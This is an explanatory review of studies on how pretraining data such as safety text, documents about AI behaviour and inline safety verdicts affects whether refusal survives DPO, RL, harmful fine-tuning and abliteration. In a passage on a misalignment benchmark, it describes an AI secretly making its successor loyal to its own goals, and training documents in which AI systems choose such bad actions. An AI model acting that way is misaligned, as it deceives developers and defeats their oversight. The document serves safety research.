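Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, kept the amount of training constant. They took a checkpoint of the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights after 49 billion tokens and continued pretraining from it in six separate branches. Each branch received 500 million more tokens from a single source:

- web pages selected for educational value
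- web pages from DCLM, a collection with a different filter
- writing about how AI should behave, such as published rules for models and surveys of people's values
- safety text, consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset that favours helpful answers. The team ran this post-training with three seeds.

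After SFT, a developer who tested both branches would have had no reason to prefer the safety-text branch. It refused 88.2% of harmful requests, compared with 89.5% for the web-text branch, and the two scored similarly on instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the web-text branch's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%, but lowered the safety-text branch's by only 24.0, to about 64%. The next table shows the drop on each set of harmful requests and includes a version that went straight from the checkpoint to SFT.

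| Harmful requests | No extra pretraining | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety-text branch started slightly lower, so a head start can't explain why it ended higher. In a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so a smaller DPO update doesn't explain it either. Memorised refusal phrases are also an unlikely explanation, because the writing about AI behaviour contains more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave little protection. The mathematics and the DCLM pages also gave little protection.

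The effect of the synthetic educational text is harder to explain. The text protected refusal well on XSTest but poorly on AdvBench, and after DPO the overall refusal rate of its branch didn't differ significantly from that of the safety-text branch (p = 0.59). Apparently, something other than safety content can provide part of the protection. With only three seeds per branch, the tests could also have missed moderate differences, both here and in the comparison after SFT.

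Reinforcement learning weakened refusal, as DPO did. Lu and colleagues used RL to teach the two main branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached an accuracy of about 59%. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and by 6.1 in the safety-text branch. This was a side effect, since the reward covered only arithmetic. The weakening of refusal, which Latif and colleagues also found with DPO in their tests of Olmo 3, is therefore not specific to preference data.

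The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases in the first 300 characters of each response. This method agreed with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 97% to 99% of responses. But keeping more refusals didn't clearly make the model less harmful, as the two branches' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness when rated with WildGuard. The safety-text branch kept a broad tendency to refuse rather than a policy on what to refuse. It also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability.

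### The same texts in reverse order

To test order directly, Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of DCLM web pages. Only the order differed. These are the points of refusal that DPO then removed:

| Harmful requests | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |
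| Average | 35.9 | 20.9 |

The version that saw the safety text first lost about as much refusal as the ordinary web-text branch, which had seen no safety text. The two versions trained on safety text had the same data, so the 15-point difference between them must come from the order, apart from some variation between seeds. This is direct evidence that the order of the data matters as well as its content.

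The web pages probably overwrote much of what the safety text had changed. SFT also came between the safety text and DPO, but it left the protection in place, probably because it changed the model less. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was about a quarter of the rate used for the extra pretraining, and its 100,000 examples probably contain far fewer than 500 million tokens.

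Starting safety data early helped in some of the tests by Sam and colleagues, but that doesn't contradict this result. They varied when the safety data started but always continued it to the end of pretraining, so none of their models trained on a long stretch of ordinary text afterwards. Lu and colleagues varied how recently the safety data had ended.

The effect also appeared in Pythia-1B, again after about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. DPO lowered the web-text version's refusal rate from 84.3% to 59.0%, a drop of 25.3 points. It lowered the safety-text version's rate from 79.6% to 69.1%, a drop of 10.5 points.

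### Why longer pretraining weakens the effect

Pretraining on 49 billion tokens is very short by current standards. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to later OLMo 2 checkpoints, the advantage of safety text over web text shrank:

| Tokens before the final 500 million | Final text as a share of earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
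| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points from the main comparison because it includes test requests that also appear in the safety text. At 504 billion tokens, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.5 points, so the true effect there could be zero.

Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share of safety text. To support this, they returned to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and used less safety text. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost vanished with 5 million. However, 50 million tokens at that checkpoint and 500 million at the next one are both about 0.1% of earlier training, and only the first gave a clear result, so the share may not be the whole explanation.

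Longer pretraining may also make refusal more durable by itself. The web-text version trained on 4 trillion tokens still refused 85.1% of harmful requests on average after DPO. DPO therefore lowered its refusal rate by at most about 15 points, compared with 32.2 at the early checkpoint, so there was a much smaller drop for safety text to prevent.

If the share of safety text matters rather than the total amount, the method requires a lot of safety text for large models. One percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model is about 59 billion tokens, more than half the number used in its midtraining.

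### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data could influence safety behaviours other than refusal. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research on deceptive models to films about murderous computers, and a model that takes the role of an AI might imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, using 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining.

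They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is how often a model picks the bad option. They asked every question with the options in both orders, so guessing would give a score of about 50%.

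Other language models wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions, including news articles, research papers and stories. In one set, AI systems choose the good action and explain why they avoid the other. In a second set, they choose the bad one. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens for one model. For another model, the team removed most text about AI, including text about the film computer HAL. The scores, in percent, were:

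| Training data | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, questions without documents | After SFT and DPO, questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |

The documents about well-behaved AI reduced the score from 45% to 9%. The ordinary base model had been close to guessing, so the documents created a strong preference where there had been almost none. The effect carried over to questions for which the team had written no documents, though Claude Opus 4.5 had written those questions too, from similar sources. Stories about kind AI companions in everyday settings helped much less, so the documents may work mainly because they describe situations like those in the test.

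Much of the difference remained after post-training. SFT and DPO reduced the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 35.5 points to 21.7. The score of the model with good examples rose slightly, from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the safety examples, which mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than choices such as deceiving a developer. Post-training aimed directly at such choices might have closed more of the gap. Their post-training also didn't include RL.

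The team then moved the documents to later stages. The next table shows the scores on questions with matching documents.

| When the documents arrive | Good AI, base | Good AI, after SFT and DPO | Bad AI, base | Bad AI, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only (0.5 billion) | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| A final stage after midtraining (0.5 billion) | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

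In the base models, the documents had a stronger effect in both directions when they were added later in training, even though the late versions were trained on less than a tenth as many tokens of them. The documents made up half of the final stage's 1 billion tokens, compared with about 1% of midtraining, so the last two rows differ in the amount and concentration of the documents as well as in timing.

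After post-training, the documents about bad AI even had opposite effects depending on when the models had seen them. The model that had seen them throughout scored better than the ordinary model's 34.9%, while the two that had seen them late scored worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but acknowledge that they lack a clear explanation. They could train each version only once, so a repeat might not show the same reversal.

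### Safety verdicts before and after fine-tuning

A model could also learn in pretraining to check what it writes. In the main experiment of *Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, Li and colleagues split pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted after each a short verdict from a small classifier on whether the passage was safe. After an unsafe verdict, they added a marker that ends the text. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

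They first tested the base models, before any fine-tuning, by having them continue the beginnings of harmful texts. The ordinary model produced harmful content in 9.89% of cases and the model with verdicts in 2.92%. A third model, whose verdicts came with a short hint linking one passage to the next, did so in 1.01%. SFT can't be responsible for these differences. However, the two models with verdicts had learned to end a text after an unsafe verdict, so some of the reduction may come from stopping early rather than refusing.

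The team also trained four versions of the model, with verdicts added to the SFT examples, the pretraining text, both or neither. All four versions received ordinary safety examples in SFT. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in three attack tests, each named after the collection of requests it uses.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in SFT | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
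| No | No | 21.19 | 35.70 | 64.24 |
| Yes | No | 22.37 | 60.15 | 65.45 |
| No | Yes | 4.89 | 7.41 | 17.68 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.89 | 1.56 | 7.47 |

Safety verdicts in pretraining alone clearly changed the base model but gave no protection after ordinary SFT. Verdicts in SFT alone gave most of the protection, and verdicts in both stages worked best. Verdicts in pretraining therefore helped only when SFT continued in the same format. The two sets of verdicts differed in amount and in the text around them, so this isn't an exact test of moving the same data from one stage to the other. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also counted vague signs of willingness to help as unsafe, which makes the rates of unsafe responses look high.

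Even safety data in both stages didn't make refusal permanent. The model with verdicts in both stages gave unsafe responses to 20.75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, and to 79.50% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. With two safeguards, the rates were 0% and 7.00%, but a provider can apply these safeguards only if it controls both the fine-tuning and the use of the model.

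Li and colleagues tested SafeLM for comparison. It scored 13.1% on IFEval, which measures instruction following, while their own ordinary model scored 27.4%. They attribute SafeLM's lower score to its frequent refusals of harmless requests. The two models also had different post-training, which may explain part of the gap.

### Which ingredients make refusal durable

SafeLM combines several kinds of safety data, and its developers released versions with different combinations. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared these versions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after an attack that suppresses refusal inside a model.

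The version trained on safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the attack, but complied with many of them afterward. Adding either warning tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusal more durable, and the version that combined all of these changed least. As in the comparison of the six OLMo 2 branches, testing the finished model gave little indication of how well its refusals would last.

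Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but they didn't test this, because every version with refusal dialogues also included rewritten text. The names of the released files suggest that the complete version also had different instruction tuning, so its durability may not come entirely from its pretraining data. The use of ChatGPT 5 to label the responses is less of a concern, since its labels correlated at 0.98 with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

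### Whether the stage itself matters

If later training partly overwrites earlier training, that would explain many of these results, including the reversed order in OLMo 2, the strong effect of late documents on base models, and the disappearance of the verdict habit after ordinary SFT. On this account, SFT shapes refusal so strongly because it comes late and uses the format in which people later talk to the model, not because of anything else special about the stage.

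Overwriting doesn't explain every result. The safety text in OLMo 2 made no visible difference after SFT, yet it affected how much refusal DPO removed. Earlier data can evidently change how a model responds to further training without changing its current behavior. The cause is unknown. Lu and colleagues looked for a difference between the two branches along the refusal direction, but that direction didn't cleanly separate them.

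None of these teams compared the same refusal dialogues placed early in pretraining, at the end of pretraining, and in SFT, with the same number of tokens and the same loss. If only recency mattered, the last two placements should produce similar refusal rates, and the first should produce the lowest. A higher rate after SFT than after the end of pretraining would suggest that the stage matters. Testing this would need several pretraining runs for each placement, preferably with models of more than 6.9 billion weights, the largest size these teams pretrained themselves.
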